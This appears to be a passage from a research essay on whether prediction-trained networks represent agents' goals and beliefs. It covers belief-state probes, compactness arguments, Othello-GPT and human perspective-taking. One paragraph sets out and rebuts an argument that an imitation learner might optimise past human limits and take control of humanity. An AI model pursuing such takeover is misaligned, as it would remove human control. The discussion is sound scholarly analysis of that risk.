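Bellot and colleagues derive an exact condition under which an observer can rule out at least one decision after such an intervention. This is generally easier when the intervention sets a variable to a value that was already common in training. Observing the agent in several environments narrows the possibilities further. But if the agent is aware that something about its environment has changed and nobody has specified how, the observer cannot rule out any decision, no matter how long it has watched the agent.

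These results concern what anyone could infer about an agent, so they apply to a trained predictor as much as to a human observer. Text is a richer record than a log of treatments because it describes people in many situations and often includes what they think. But it may still not be enough to determine the particular belief that a new prediction depends on.

### Belief states in trained networks

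Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on the output of hidden Markov models whose belief states they could calculate. One of these models, Mess3, has three hidden states and emits three kinds of token. Each belief state consists of three probabilities that add up to one, so it can be plotted as a point in a triangle. The possible points form a fractal. Shai and colleagues recorded the 64 numbers that the network held for each token after its last layer and fitted a linear map from them to the correct belief states. The mapped points formed the same fractal, which sharpened during training. The fractal also appeared when they fitted the map on 20% of the inputs and tested it on the rest. When they fitted the map to belief states shuffled among the inputs, it sent every point to the centre of the triangle.

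Mess3 is a weaker test of whether networks represent belief states than the fractal pictures suggest. Each belief state in this process corresponds to exactly one set of next-token probabilities through an invertible linear map. Any network that predicts the next token well must contain something close to those probabilities, and a linear probe would find the same fractal in them.

A second source avoids this problem. It emits two random bits, then a bit that is 1 if exactly one of them was 1, and repeats. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same next-token forecast. The final layer did not represent the belief states well, but the activations of all layers combined did. Shai and colleagues compared the distances between pairs of belief states as the network represented them with the true distances, and got an $R^2$ of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit. The distances between next-token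 forecasts gave only 0.31. So the network kept distinctions that mattered only for later tokens. The mathematics does not require a linear representation of the belief states, and someone has built a transformer by hand that predicts this source perfectly without one.

The 2024 experiments probed the representations but did not intervene on them, and used sources with at most five hidden states. A follow-up, *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (Piotrowski et al., 2025), gives an algorithm that attention could use to carry out a constrained version of the belief update. Other researchers have since intervened on the representations and studied larger models.

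In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open language models strings of 20,000 letters generated by 40 hidden Markov models, most of them newly designed. The language models had to learn the pattern from the string itself. At the best layer, linear probes recovered the belief states with an $R^2$ between 0.83 and 0.99. When the researchers replaced the encoding of one belief state in the activations with that of another, the models' forecasts moved to match the new belief state. Inserting a random belief state did not move the forecasts towards that same target.

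The outputs were less impressive than the probe results. Qwen3.5-9B's forecasts were typically about as accurate as those of a predictor that remembers only the last four or so letters. Balcells and colleagues found signs that the activations contained more useful information than the output reflected. They also found that probes did surprisingly well on activations from strings with almost no memory, so part of the high $R^2$ comes from something other than tracking the full process. They selected processes that language models predict well. They leave open whether the extra information in the belief state affects forecasts beyond the next token.

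*Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) studies networks trained on a source with several parts. The researchers combined five independent sources into a single stream of tokens, with no sign in any token that it had parts. Tracking every combination of hidden states would take 242 dimensions, while tracking each source separately takes 10, and the networks ended up using about 10. When the researchers made the sources depend on each other, so that separate tracking lost accuracy, the networks still tracked them separately early in training and only gradually moved away from doing so.

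Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in feedback*, extended this to interacting sources, which they call agents. Each agent receives the other's last output, emits its own and updates its memory. A transformer trained on the joint stream held a separate belief state for each agent, which linear probes recovered with an $R^2$ of at least 0.992. When Ehrlich and colleagues inserted a different belief about one agent, the transformer's forecast moved about 98% of the way to the correct forecast for the altered beliefs. In a version of the telephone game with up to five agents, the number of dimensions grew in proportion to the number of agents, whereas tracking every combination of the agents' states would have required exponential growth. The separation depended on seeing both agents' outputs. With one agent's outputs hidden, an optimal predictor needs about 22 dimensions instead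 of 8, and the trained networks also used more dimensions.

The "agents" in these experiments are small random automata without goals, and the beliefs are the predictor's beliefs about which memory state each automaton is in. Ehrlich and colleagues also prove that any joint process can be described as parts interacting in this way, so two halves of a weather map would count as agents in this sense. The experiments are good evidence that training on prediction produces belief states over hidden variables, often separately for each part of the source. They don't establish that a network trained on people's behaviour uses variables for what those people want, because other variables may carry the same predictive information.

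### Why results about controllers prove less

The classic source for Kralisch's point about regulation is a 1970 paper by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby, who claimed that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. This "good regulator theorem" is famous but not well established. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) reports complaints that the theorem's definitions of "model" and "goodness" are loose and that the proof doesn't clearly support the main claim.

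Suppose a porter has to open the correct door for our walker. If one lever opens both doors, he can pull it every time without tracking anything. If each door has its own lever, he can wait until she is well on her way and look at which half of the corridor she is in. A predictor with the lowest log loss has to keep the whole count, because log loss penalizes every error in its probabilities, including errors that would never change what the porter does. However, a porter whose levers move the doors needs to know what his own actions will do, while a base model in training never has to learn what its outputs will do.

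*A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) proves a more careful version of the good regulator theorem. Any system that successfully regulates its environment can be interpreted as having beliefs about that environment and updating them consistently. This interpretation is optional, and a simpler model may make more sense of the same system. The result is close to Dennett's intentional stance and does not establish what is inside the system.

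*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) addresses internal memory more directly. It considers agents that bet on what they will observe after a given series of actions, and measures regret, the proportion by which an agent's chance of winning falls short of the best possible. Suppose an event has a probability of 0.9 after one history and 0.1 after another, but the agent's memory is the same after both. The agent must then bet the same way in both cases. The bet that wins 90% of the time after one history wins only 10% of the time after the other, so regret is about 0.89 there and 0.44 on average. Low average regret over many such bets therefore rules out memories that fail to distinguish histories after which the best bets are opposite and confident. Nayebi calls results of this kind selection theorems, because good performance selects for internal structure. They don't require the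 agent to be optimal, and they cover agents that see only part of their environment.

This resembles the argument for causal states, but its conclusion is weaker. Nayebi proves that even perfect yes-or-no bets don't in general reveal the probabilities behind them, since a sensible agent bets the same way at 0.6 as at 0.9. Log loss does distinguish the two. The theorems also require an agent to track only the distinctions that its tasks test. An agent that has only bet on walkers in corridors with fixed doors can have zero regret by just counting steps.

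## The compactness argument

Two internal structures that give the same forecasts have the same log loss, but one may take fewer bits to write down. According to the compactness argument, the shorter structure for predicting an agent is usually one that describes its goals, beliefs and planning ability, because a few facts about these explain much of its behaviour, even when that behaviour is intricate. Training favours short descriptions, so predictors will come to describe agents in these terms.

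Kralisch left the phrase "compact complexity" undefined, and this reading of it best supports his conclusion. The premise about agents holds up fairly well, although people's habits and mistakes complicate it. The premise about training is weaker, because training does not measure the length of the program a network learns.

### Description length

The description length of some data is the number of bits needed to state a model together with the data encoded by that model:

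$$L(M) + L(D \mid M).$$

With an ideal code, $L(D \mid M)$ is the model's total log loss on the data, and $L(M)$ is the number of bits needed to describe the model. For the 100-step walk down the corridor, stating the walker's door first cuts the record from 100 bits to about 48, if the encoder and decoder already know how walkers behave.

Dennett's essay *Real Patterns* (1991) uses the same idea, counting a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than a bit-by-bit list. Ascribing desires to his lectern fails this test because "it stays put" predicts as much in fewer bits.

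### A grid with a hundred cells

Suppose agents live on a grid of 100 cells and can move up, down, left or right. Each agent heads for one particular cell by the shortest route, and a fixed rule settles ties. For each agent, a predictor could store a table that gives the agent's move in every cell. With four possible moves, each entry takes two bits, so the table takes 200 bits.

Alternatively, the predictor could store the agent's goal. Naming one cell out of 100 takes $\log_2 100 \approx 6.6$ bits. To get from the goal to the moves, the predictor also needs a planner, which is a program that works out the shortest route from any cell to any other. Say that the planner takes 2,000 bits. All the agents can share it, so for $n$ agents the comparison is

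$$200\,n \qquad\text{against}\qquad 2000 + 6.6\,n.$$

For ten agents, the tables are slightly shorter, at 2,000 bits against 2,066 for the planner. For eleven, the planner is shorter, at 2,073 bits against 2,200, and each additional agent saves another 193 bits.

The same scheme can encode beliefs. An agent might wrongly believe that a wall stands between two neighbouring cells, and someone who saw only its detours would find them hard to explain. The grid has 180 pairs of neighbouring cells, so specifying the imagined wall takes about 7.5 bits. If the planner accepts beliefs as an input, it can compute every detour the agent will make from those bits.

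The planner saves more bits when circumstances change. If real walls move and the predictor can see them, a table works for only one layout, and each new layout needs another 200 bits. The goal still takes 6.6 bits. Even for a single agent, the planner and goal together therefore take fewer bits than the tables once the predictor has watched that agent in eleven layouts.

These numbers overstate the planner's advantage, because a predictor has to account only for the moves in its data and may see each agent just once. A ten-step walk takes 20 bits to list, so storing a goal instead saves 13.4 bits per agent, and the planner shortens the total description only from the 150th agent onward. This threshold is not a great obstacle for a language model, whose training text contains millions of people.

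A more important problem is that a table is a weak alternative to a planner. On an open grid, the predictor can use the rule "go sideways to the goal's column, then up or down to its row", which takes far fewer than 2,000 bits and needs no search. Because this rule still contains the goal, a predictor that used it would have an agent description without any agent emulation. A planner would be worth storing only if walls forced detours. Compactness therefore supports variables for goals in more situations than it supports planning.

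### Weighing agents against devices

In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018) turned Dennett's stances into a calculation of this kind. They describe a system either as a *device*, by stating what it outputs for each input, or as an *agent*, by stating what it is trying to maximise. They then calculate the probability that the system is an agent, for an observer who sees only its behaviour.

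Let $x$ be the system's inputs and $y$ its outputs. The observer considers many possible devices $d$ and many possible goals $u$, each with a weight, and averages the probabilities that they give to the observed outputs:

$$M_d(y \mid x) = \sum_d w_d\, d(y \mid x), \qquad M_g(y \mid x) = \sum_u w_u\, \pi_u(y \mid x).$$

Here $\pi_u$ is the behaviour of an agent that usually takes the best action for goal $u$ and sometimes takes another. In the idealised version, a device whose description takes $\ell$ bits gets a weight of $2^{-\ell}$, so each extra bit halves its weight. If the observer starts out giving "agent" and "device" a probability of 1/2 each, Bayes' rule yields

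$$P(\text{agent} \mid x, y) = \frac{M_g(y \mid x)}{M_g(y \mid x) + M_d(y \mid x)}.$$

Taking logarithms turns this back into a comparison of lengths. The odds in favour of "agent" are $2^{\,L_d - L_g}$, where $L_d = -\log_2 M_d$ and $L_g = -\log_2 M_g$ are the numbers of bits each kind of description needs for the behaviour. The odds double for each bit by which the agent description is shorter.

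Orseau and colleagues tested this on a triangle that moves around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The agent descriptions allow four goals, one per balloon. In the device descriptions, the triangle's next move can depend on its last move and what is in front of it, which gives 24 situations and about $10^{14}$ possible devices. The experimenter chose the triangle's moves. The table gives the results, converted to bits.

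| What the triangle did | Bits as a device | Bits as an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 26.0 | 54.1 |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | 29.0 | 65.7 |
| Went straight to a balloon | 26.2 | 16.3 |
| Took 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | 120.5 | 103.9 |
| Headed for one balloon, then switched to another | 93.0 | 43.7 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 204.3 | 207.9 |

Describing the circling triangle by a goal takes more than the 50 bits needed to guess each of its 25 steps at random. For the triangle that turned at walls, the reactive rule "when there is a wall in front, turn right" is simpler than a goal of avoiding walls. The triangle that took a slow route to a balloon wasted 30 steps, but describing it by its goal still saved 16.6 bits, which gives odds of nearly 100,000 to one in favour of "agent". The balloon was hard to reach, so a reactive device would have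 been unlikely to reach it at all. An agent can therefore be far from optimal and still have a shorter description in terms of its goal.

The result for the triangle that switched goals depends on what the observer counts as an agent. The 43.7-bit figure comes from a mixture that allows occasional goal changes with a small penalty. With one fixed goal for the whole trajectory, the agent description took 132.9 bits, which was longer than the device description.

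Orseau and colleagues don't count the planner's length as part of the agent description. In the grid example, that would mean leaving out the 2,000 bits. They notice the difficulty in a version that also penalizes devices for computing time, where everything might start to look like an agent, and they suggest counting the goal's length twice to compensate. Without the time penalty, the problem is limited because a device can be any program, including a planner with a goal written into it. The device description of an agent is then longer than the agent description by at most the length of the planner.

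The most striking of their informal examples is AlphaGo's policy network, which can play go at a high level without looking ahead. A mechanical description of the network would be mostly a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win at the game of go" takes one line. But that line predicts a move only for someone who can work out which moves win. The rules of go determine this in principle, but the search would be impossibly long, and the network doesn't always find the best move anyway. To forecast the network's moves in a reasonable time, a predictor would need much of the same skill, which takes far more than one line to write down.

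### People who follow scripts

Sometimes a habit is an even shorter description of behavior than a goal. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a pedestrian at a crosswalk. An observer can predict what she will do from the rule "wait for the green light, then go", without inferring her destination or preferences.

Jha and colleagues built a system called ROTE that predicts behaviour from scripts of this kind. It gives a language model a record $h$ of what an agent has seen and done, and the language model writes many short Python programs $\lambda$ that might have produced the behaviour. ROTE then weights the programs by Bayes' rule,

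$$p(\lambda \mid h) \;\propto\; p(\lambda) \prod_i p(a_i \mid o_i, \lambda),$$

where $o_i$ is what the agent saw at step $i$ and $a_i$ is what it did. Each program gives a high probability to the action it computes and shares the remainder among the others. To forecast the next action, ROTE runs the most probable programs and averages their answers.

Jha and colleagues compared ROTE with a neural network that imitates actions, a language model that predicts the next action directly, and AutoToM, which infers an agent's beliefs and goals and predicts the actions that follow from them. They tested all four on a grid where agents carry coloured blocks and in a simulated home where a robot does chores. ROTE was the most accurate in both, by as much as 50%. Its scripts also transferred best when the same agent was placed in a new environment.

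The grid experiments favoured scripts, however, because the agents ran ten programs that the researchers had written by hand, and in the test on people, ten participants acted out those same routines. Even so, human observers predicted some of the routines better than ROTE did, including "patrol the grid clockwise" and the goal-directed "move all pink blocks to the corner of the grid". ROTE did better than people on routines such as "move up if possible, otherwise down".

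The simulated home is a better test because language models controlled its agents and pursued goals such as tidying a bedroom. ROTE still did best. But when Jha and colleagues limited its programs to a fixed set of states and transitions, accuracy dropped significantly compared with free-form code, and they suggest that planning-based methods might suit such settings better. Free-form code can also contain goals. In one example, ROTE is shown a robot picking up a toy and putting it on a chair, and produces a program for bringing toys to chairs. That program seems equivalent to a record of what the robot is trying to do.

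The premise about agents therefore needs qualifying, because a predictor that looks for short descriptions will use habits where people behave habitually, and goals where circumstances vary too much for habits to cover. If the traffic lights fail, a pedestrian's habit of waiting for the green light no longer helps predict what they will do, but their goal of crossing the road still does.

### People who make mistakes

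People also pursue their goals badly. Random slips make little difference to the argument. If an agent on the grid takes a random wrong turn 10% of the time, each move takes about 0.63 bits to record, whether the predictor represents the agent's intentions or uses a table. Systematic mistakes are a bigger problem, because a planner with human blind spots takes more bits to describe than one without them. For example, a predictor could forecast the mistakes of a chess beginner who keeps overlooking bishops at the far end of a diagonal, but only if its description of her includes that blind spot.

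In *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019), Krueger raised a safety concern based on this argument. He argued that a flexible model with a preference for simplicity, if it learns to imitate human decisions, should end up with a good approximation of the process behind them, including planning, but probably not the exact process. People plan over a limited stretch of time, for example, and the model might learn to plan without that limit, which could be dangerous. Krueger was unsure how much this mattered, and allowed that mistakes in imitating people might be fairly harmless.

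*Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) restates the argument in a stronger form. In this version, "accomplish X (optimally)" is often a simpler concept than "accomplish X as a human would", so an imitator will at some point find that the simplest description of some human actions is that they accomplish X optimally. In similar situations it will then pursue X optimally instead of as a human would, and the optimal way to accomplish almost anything involves first taking control of humanity.

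Cohen and Hutter accept that the optimal version may be simpler, but deny that it would describe the data. No human has ever behaved optimally in a sense that includes taking over the world as a precaution. Even very thorough human effort, such as spending hours on the wording of a paper, looks nothing like that. They think the argument is attractive because it conflates two kinds of competence, sensible, high-quality work, which appears in human data, and seizing every available resource, which does not.

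They add that a predictor has to model its whole dataset. Even if people always happened to act optimally in a few kinds of situation, a model that treated them as perfect optimisers in those situations and as human in all others would be "curiously cumbersome". Treating them as human throughout would be simpler.

Simple arithmetic supports their reply. Suppose one planner for the grid looks any distance ahead, another looks only as far as people do, and stating that limit takes ten bits. Each planner gives a probability of 0.9 to the move it works out and splits the other 0.1 equally among the remaining three. Whenever the planners disagree and the person does what the limited one predicted, the unlimited planner loses $\log_2(0.9/0.033) \approx 4.8$ bits more. Three such moments save more bits than stating the limit takes. Many people also have the same limits, so a predictor needs to state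 most of them only once. If human weaknesses added 500 bits to the shared planner, it would shorten the total description from the thirteenth agent instead of the eleventh.

The reply leaves a smaller version of the worry standing. If the two planners agree about everything in the training data, the shorter one has the advantage, and it may go too far in a situation that never came up. A network might also learn to plan before it learns where people stop planning, and overestimate them for part of its training. These would be errors about how far ahead people look, which is a long way from predicting that they will take over the world. (Cohen and Hutter also reply to arguments that some process inside an imitator might pursue aims of its own, which is a different question.)

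### Whether training favours short descriptions

One kind of predictor does favour short descriptions. It is due to Ray Solomonoff, who proposed in the 1960s to average the forecasts of all possible programs, each with a weight of $2^{-\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the program's length in bits. Call the average $M$, and suppose that one program $d^*$ describes the data well. Since $M$ includes $d^*$ with its weight, $M(D) \ge 2^{-\ell}\, d^*(D)$ for any data $D$, and taking logarithms gives

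$$-\log_2 M(D) \;\le\; -\log_2 d^*(D) + \ell.$$

Solomonoff's predictor therefore loses at most $\ell$ bits, over any amount of data, compared with someone who knew the right program from the start. If the right program were our 2,000-bit planner with one agent's goal, the predictor would lose about 2,007 bits in total and then predict that agent as well as the program does. Jha and colleagues cite this theory as a reason to ask for short scripts. However, no computer can run Solomonoff's predictor exactly, and it doesn't account for the programs' running time.

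Gradient descent lowers the $L(D \mid M)$ term of the description length but doesn't penalize $L(M)$. A network with 100 million parameters stays the same size whether those parameters implement one planner or thousands of tables.

There are still two indirect reasons to expect training to have some preference for shorter descriptions. First, a network has a limited number of parameters, and those that store a table for one agent can't be used for other things. This is the condition Kralisch attached to his point about simulation, that storage should be scarcer than processing. Second, most of the text in a language model's training data is new to the model when it has to predict it. A table of what earlier people did doesn't help predict a stranger, but a network that can guess the stranger's goal from her first few moves will predict the rest better. Here training favours representing the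 goal because it generalises, and the goal's shortness matters only so far as short descriptions generalise better. Experiments on planets and board games bear on whether these indirect pressures are strong enough.

### Planets without Newton

Newton's law of gravitation describes orbits very compactly. The force between a planet and its sun is proportional to $m_1 m_2 / r^2$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are their masses and $r$ is the distance between them. Every orbit follows from this law and the laws of motion. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model trained to predict orbits would learn this law. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated sequences of planetary positions. It predicted positions in solar systems it had not seen almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999.

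To find out what the transformer had learned, Vafa and colleagues trained it a little further on a new task, predicting the forces on planets. A physicist who knows Newton's laws needs only a few examples to recognise that a column of numbers gives the force on a planet. They gave the transformer 1% of the true forces in our solar system, and it predicted the rest badly. They then trained it on force strengths from 10,000 solar systems and used a program that searches for formulas to summarise its predictions. In one sample of solar systems, the best formula made the force proportional to $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$. Five samples gave five different formulas, all nonsensical. When they gave a model the true masses, positions and velocities instead, the same procedure recovered Newton's law.

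This result is good evidence that a network can predict almost perfectly without learning the short description behind its data, but weaker evidence that the transformer had no compact description at all. A planet's mass hardly affects its own orbit, so keeping track of the mass would barely improve a model's predictions of orbits, even though the force depends on it.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace the failure to the design of the transformer. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token. The tokens for neighbouring bins had nothing in common at the start of training, so the transformer had to learn which positions were close together. Liu and colleagues found that the trained transformer had learned this only roughly. The best linear estimate of a coordinate from its token had an $R^2$ of 0.86, and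 points on a circle broke up into four blurred clouds. The transformer therefore lacked the reliable measure of distance it needed to find a law that depends on distance.

Liu and colleagues then trained transformers on continuous coordinates, adding some noise to the input to keep small errors from building up. These transformers learned to fit ellipses to the planets' paths, which is how Johannes Kepler described orbits decades before Newton. When the researchers also limited a transformer's input to the most recent positions, it represented forces instead. An ellipse through many past positions and a force acting at the present moment are both short descriptions of an orbit, and the number of past positions in the input determined which one the transformer learned.

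Like the count of steps in the corridor, the ellipse works as long as circumstances stay the same, but it gives the wrong answer if a second star comes close. Similarly, a predictor of people might learn a compact summary of someone's habits that leaves out her goals, and compactness alone would not be a reason to reject it.

### Othello

The board game Othello allows a closer look at how a network arrives at its predictions. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 by 8 board. A new disc flips every line of the opponent's discs that it traps between itself and another disc of the same colour, and a move is legal only if it flips something. Li and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict legal next moves from lists of moves such as "C3, C4, D5". It received no information about the board or the rules.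 The moves were random, so the hidden variable for Othello-GPT to discover was the state of the board, not the players' goals.

Li and colleagues used nonlinear probes to read the state of each square from Othello-GPT's activations with 88% to 98% accuracy, while linear probes reached only 76% to 79%. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda et al., 2023) found that linear probes work well if they classify discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of by colour. When researchers edited the activations until the probe's output matched a different board, Othello-GPT predicted moves that were legal on the new board.

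A probe can get some squares right without information about flips, because the list of moves records who played where. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) therefore compares the probes with the accuracy available from summaries of the moves that leave out all flips. By this measure too, the case for a learned board is strongest when the probe distinguishes the player to move from the opponent. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello and concluded that all of them learned the layout of the board, with very similar features. The board is therefore a fairly secure example of a compact variable learned through training on prediction, since it takes at most 101 bits to write down, however long the game has lasted.

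The computation around OthelloGPT's record of the board is much less compact. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises the usual account, in which the network first updates this record and then uses it to find legal moves. Short algorithms exist for both steps. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an interim report from 2024, looked for such algorithms but found many local rules instead.

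One of these rules covers just four squares. If a player has moved to A4 while B4 and C4 are occupied, the rule shifts the network's estimate of B4, C4 and D4 towards one of the players. This shift is sometimes wrong, and later layers have to correct it. The researchers also counted 1,036 patterns of discs that can make a move legal. In three of the eight layers, they found individual neurons that detect 75% of these patterns almost perfectly. The network therefore stores separately most of the patterns that the game's rule for legal moves covers in one sentence. The researchers could not rule out that Othello-GPT also contains a short algorithm, and they noted that the network is very large for such a simple game, so it has plenty of room for separate rules.

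A transformer may also be unable to run the short algorithm. People track the board by updating it after each move. A comment on the report explains that a transformer can't do this, because each layer can use only what earlier layers computed for previous moves. Othello-GPT finishes its record of the board at around the fifth layer, too late for the early layers to use when they start on the next board. It would also have to apply a general rule separately at every square, and might save little by doing so. A description that is short as a computer program may therefore be long or unusable in a transformer.

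Vafa and colleagues also tested Othello networks by training them on new tasks. They gave every possible board a random label, 0 or 1, and trained a network on a few examples at a time. If the network had organised its knowledge around the board, it should give the same answer for different lists of moves that lead to the same board. On a scale where 1 is perfect, their transformer scored 0.70, no better than one that had never seen a game. It also tended to treat different boards as the same. When they trained a network to reconstruct boards, it often got the discs wrong but the set of legal moves right. It had kept enough of the board to predict the next move, much as a predictor may keep enough about a person to predict her next word.

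Chess gives another reason for caution. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) describes an opponent that chooses moves to make a probe misread the board position represented inside a chess-playing network. The opponent succeeded, but the network still followed the rules about as well as before. At least in those models, the position that the probe reads therefore has only a limited influence on predictions.

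If the Othello result carries over, a language model might also represent a goal through many local rules. Thousands of them could set a variable for David's ambition based on cues such as a question about the salary or flattery of the manager, and thousands of others could use that variable to predict what he says about Linda. That would be a description of an agent, and it would not require a planner. But the model would miss the ambition of a character who set off none of the usual cues, even if his goal was clear to any reader who understood the plot.

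## The time-pressure argument

Kralisch's other reason for expecting predictors to model agents is time pressure. He gives it only one clause in *How are simulators and agents related*, so the argument needs filling in. Spelled out, it runs:

1. A forecast of what another agent will do is useful only if it arrives before the agent acts.
2. A predictor that thinks no faster than the agent cannot emulate it in full by then.
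3. The predictor therefore needs a shortcut.
4. The available shortcut is to keep track of the agent's goals and beliefs.

If the argument works, it supports agent description and counts against agent emulation. Its weakest step is the claim that predicting from goals and beliefs is the shortcut, because predicting from cues and habits is faster still. To apply to language models, which have no deadline, the argument needs a constraint other than time.

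### A deadline of 200 milliseconds

Suppose two fencers see the same opening at the same moment. One takes 300 milliseconds (ms) to decide on an attack. The other needs 100 ms to carry out her reply, which must be complete when he moves, so she has 200 ms to predict what he will do. If she thinks as fast as he does, working through his whole decision takes her 300 ms, which is 100 ms too long.

That assumes she knows what he is after. If he might have any of five goals, such as scoring at once, drawing out her parry or running down the clock, and she considers them one at a time, she has 40 ms for each, less than a seventh of the time he spends on the decision.

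In general, let $D$ be the time he takes to decide and $R$ the time her reply takes. Let $k$ be the number of goals he might have, $p$ the number she can try at once, and $s$ her speed of thought relative to his. She can emulate him in time only if

$$\left\lceil \frac{k}{p} \right\rceil \frac{D}{s} \;\le\; D - R,$$

where the brackets round up to a whole number of rounds. With five goals tried in turn, she would have to think 7.5 times as fast as he does. If she can try all five at once, 1.5 times as fast is enough. Parallel processing therefore removes the cost of not knowing his goal, but she still can't finish in time at equal speed, because the steps of a decision depend on one another and have to happen in order.

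Some decisions can be split into parts that run in parallel, however. If he spends 100 ms sizing up the situation and then weighs four attacks in turn at 50 ms each, she could weigh all four at once and finish in 150 ms. Route-finding on the grid of 100 cells from the compactness argument is similar. A planner that checks one cell every 5 ms might need 500 ms to find a route. One that checks all the neighbours of the cells it has reached so far at once can reach any cell on an open grid within 18 rounds, or 90 ms. So simulating an equally fast agent in time is impossible only if the agent's thinking is mostly sequential or the predictor can do little work in parallel. Brains can do a lot of work in parallel, but so can the brains they predict, so the predictor gains less speed this way.

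She also doesn't have to emulate him in full. If he usually goes with the first attack that occurs to him, 40 ms of rough emulation may be enough.

She can also use what she learned before the opening appeared. During the first minute of the bout, she may have noticed that he is protecting a lead, and she can use that in the next 200 ms and in every exchange afterwards. This seems to be the strongest argument for treating goals as the shortcut. Goals usually change more slowly than moves, so a slow inference about a goal can be worth the time because many fast predictions can draw on it.

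This argument does not require the two agents to be equally fast. A predictor can wait and react to a much slower agent, such as a snail, but emulating a faster agent is even less feasible, so the need for a shortcut is greater.

### Goals or habits

The fencer can't predict which way her opponent's blade will go just from knowing that he is protecting a lead. She also has to plan as he would, which is slow, or have learned what fencers who are protecting a lead tend to do in this position. The learned association is quick, but so is one that leaves out his goal, for example that he lunges when his back heel lifts.

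Kralisch's two partial explanations, compactness and time pressure, have opposite implications for whether a predictor should contain a planner. On the grid, a shared planner took fewer bits than many tables, but reading a move from a table takes a single step, while the planner has to search for it. Kralisch's condition for simulation was that storage be scarcer than processing, and an animal with 200 ms to respond is short of processing.

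The same trade-off applies to trained networks. Hubinger and colleagues argued in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) that limits on running time make training less likely to produce a system that searches internally. Such a system has to search again each time it runs, whereas training can find good responses in advance and store them in the system. A planner would then justify its running time mainly in situations that training did not cover.

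Practice may have a similar effect in people. Apperly and Butterfill (2009), in *Do humans have two systems to track beliefs and belief-like states?*, suggest that a fencer at first has to infer what her opponent believes to know when to feint. With practice, she may come to respond directly to his movements without inferring his beliefs. They treat this as one possibility. Another is that experts still infer beliefs but do so with little effort, as a poker player might. Either way, experts are fast only in situations they have practised, and a fencer who relies on an opponent's lifted heel will be fooled by one who has learned to lift it as a feint.

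### What people track when they are quick

People predict one another constantly and often in a hurry, so experiments on people are the most direct test of whether time pressure favours representing mental states. Apperly and Butterfill argue that understanding others involves two conflicting demands, because it has to be fast enough for a fight or a conversation but flexible enough to cover anything a person could believe. They propose that people have two separate systems, one fast and one flexible.

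The flexible system takes a lot of mental effort. In Apperly and Butterfill's example, a woman reaches for the salt because she sees white grains, believes they are sugar and wants to sweeten her pie. To explain her action, an observer has to work out how her perception, belief and desire interact, and any fact could turn out to be relevant. Adults' performance on such problems varies with their general processing speed and can suffer when a second task interferes with working memory.

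On this account, the fast system tracks something simpler than belief, which Apperly and Butterfill call registration. An agent *encounters* an object when the object is within a certain region around the agent, roughly where the agent could see it. The agent *registers* the object at the place where it last encountered it. A fox that saw a hare go into a hedge registers the hare at the hedge, even after the hare has slipped out the other side unseen. An observer who tracks registrations will expect the fox to go to the hedge, and so will correctly predict an action based on a false belief without any general ability to represent beliefs.

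Registrations are efficient but limited, because they relate an agent only to objects and their properties. They can't capture the belief that there is no hare in the hedge, or how an object looks to someone on its other side. Apperly and Butterfill call these signature limits and compare them with limits in how infants handle numbers. Fourteen-month-olds who see three objects go into a box tend to reach in three times, but those who see four tend to reach in only once.

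A registration is a variable that stands in for a belief, which makes it a very reduced description of an agent. The main rival explanation is the behavioural rule that "people look for objects where they last set eyes on them". The two explanations differ less than they seem to, because anyone who applies the rule has to remember where each person last saw each object, and that is most of what a registration is.

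In an early experiment by Onishi and Baillargeon, 15-month-olds watched an actor see a slice of watermelon go into a green box. The slice then moved to a yellow box while the actor could not see it. The infants looked longer when she reached into the yellow box than when she reached into the green one, as though they were surprised that she chose the right box.

Adults in another study counted the objects they could see while a computer-generated figure stood in the scene. They were slower when the figure could see fewer objects than they could, even over a block of 52 trials in which nobody asked about the figure's view. According to *A review of level-1 visual perspective-taking*, Todd and colleagues found this interference whether participants had 600 ms or 1,200 ms to respond. So people seem to process at least what another agent can see, even under a tight deadline.

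Researchers dispute how to interpret that result. Qureshi and Monk (2018), in *Executive function underlies both perspective selection and calculation in Level-1 visual perspective*, gave 54 adults a second task that occupied working memory and concluded that even working out what the figure sees draws on general mental resources. *Spontaneous Perspective Taking in Humans?* concludes from its experiments that people do not take another's perspective spontaneously.

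Time pressure can also stop people from taking another person's perspective. *Are you thinking what I'm thinking?* describes a study by Horton and Keysar in which adults gave a listener instructions about a scene. Under time pressure, speakers stopped allowing for what they knew about the listener's view and described the scene from their own. Some researchers attribute such results to the tasks' artificial demands on attention. Still, the speakers had the relevant knowledge and didn't use it when rushed, which is the opposite of what the time-pressure argument predicts.

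The evidence about false beliefs has weakened considerably since 2009. An influential study by Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007) reported that two-year-olds look ahead to the place where a person wrongly believes an object to be. Schuwerk, Priewasser and colleagues (2018), in *The robustness and generalizability of findings on spontaneous false belief sensitivity*, failed to reproduce this in 48 two- and three-year-olds and then in a preregistered study of 78 children. *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)* (2021) concluded that the method does not reliably get children to anticipate actions, and so cannot test whether they understand false beliefs.

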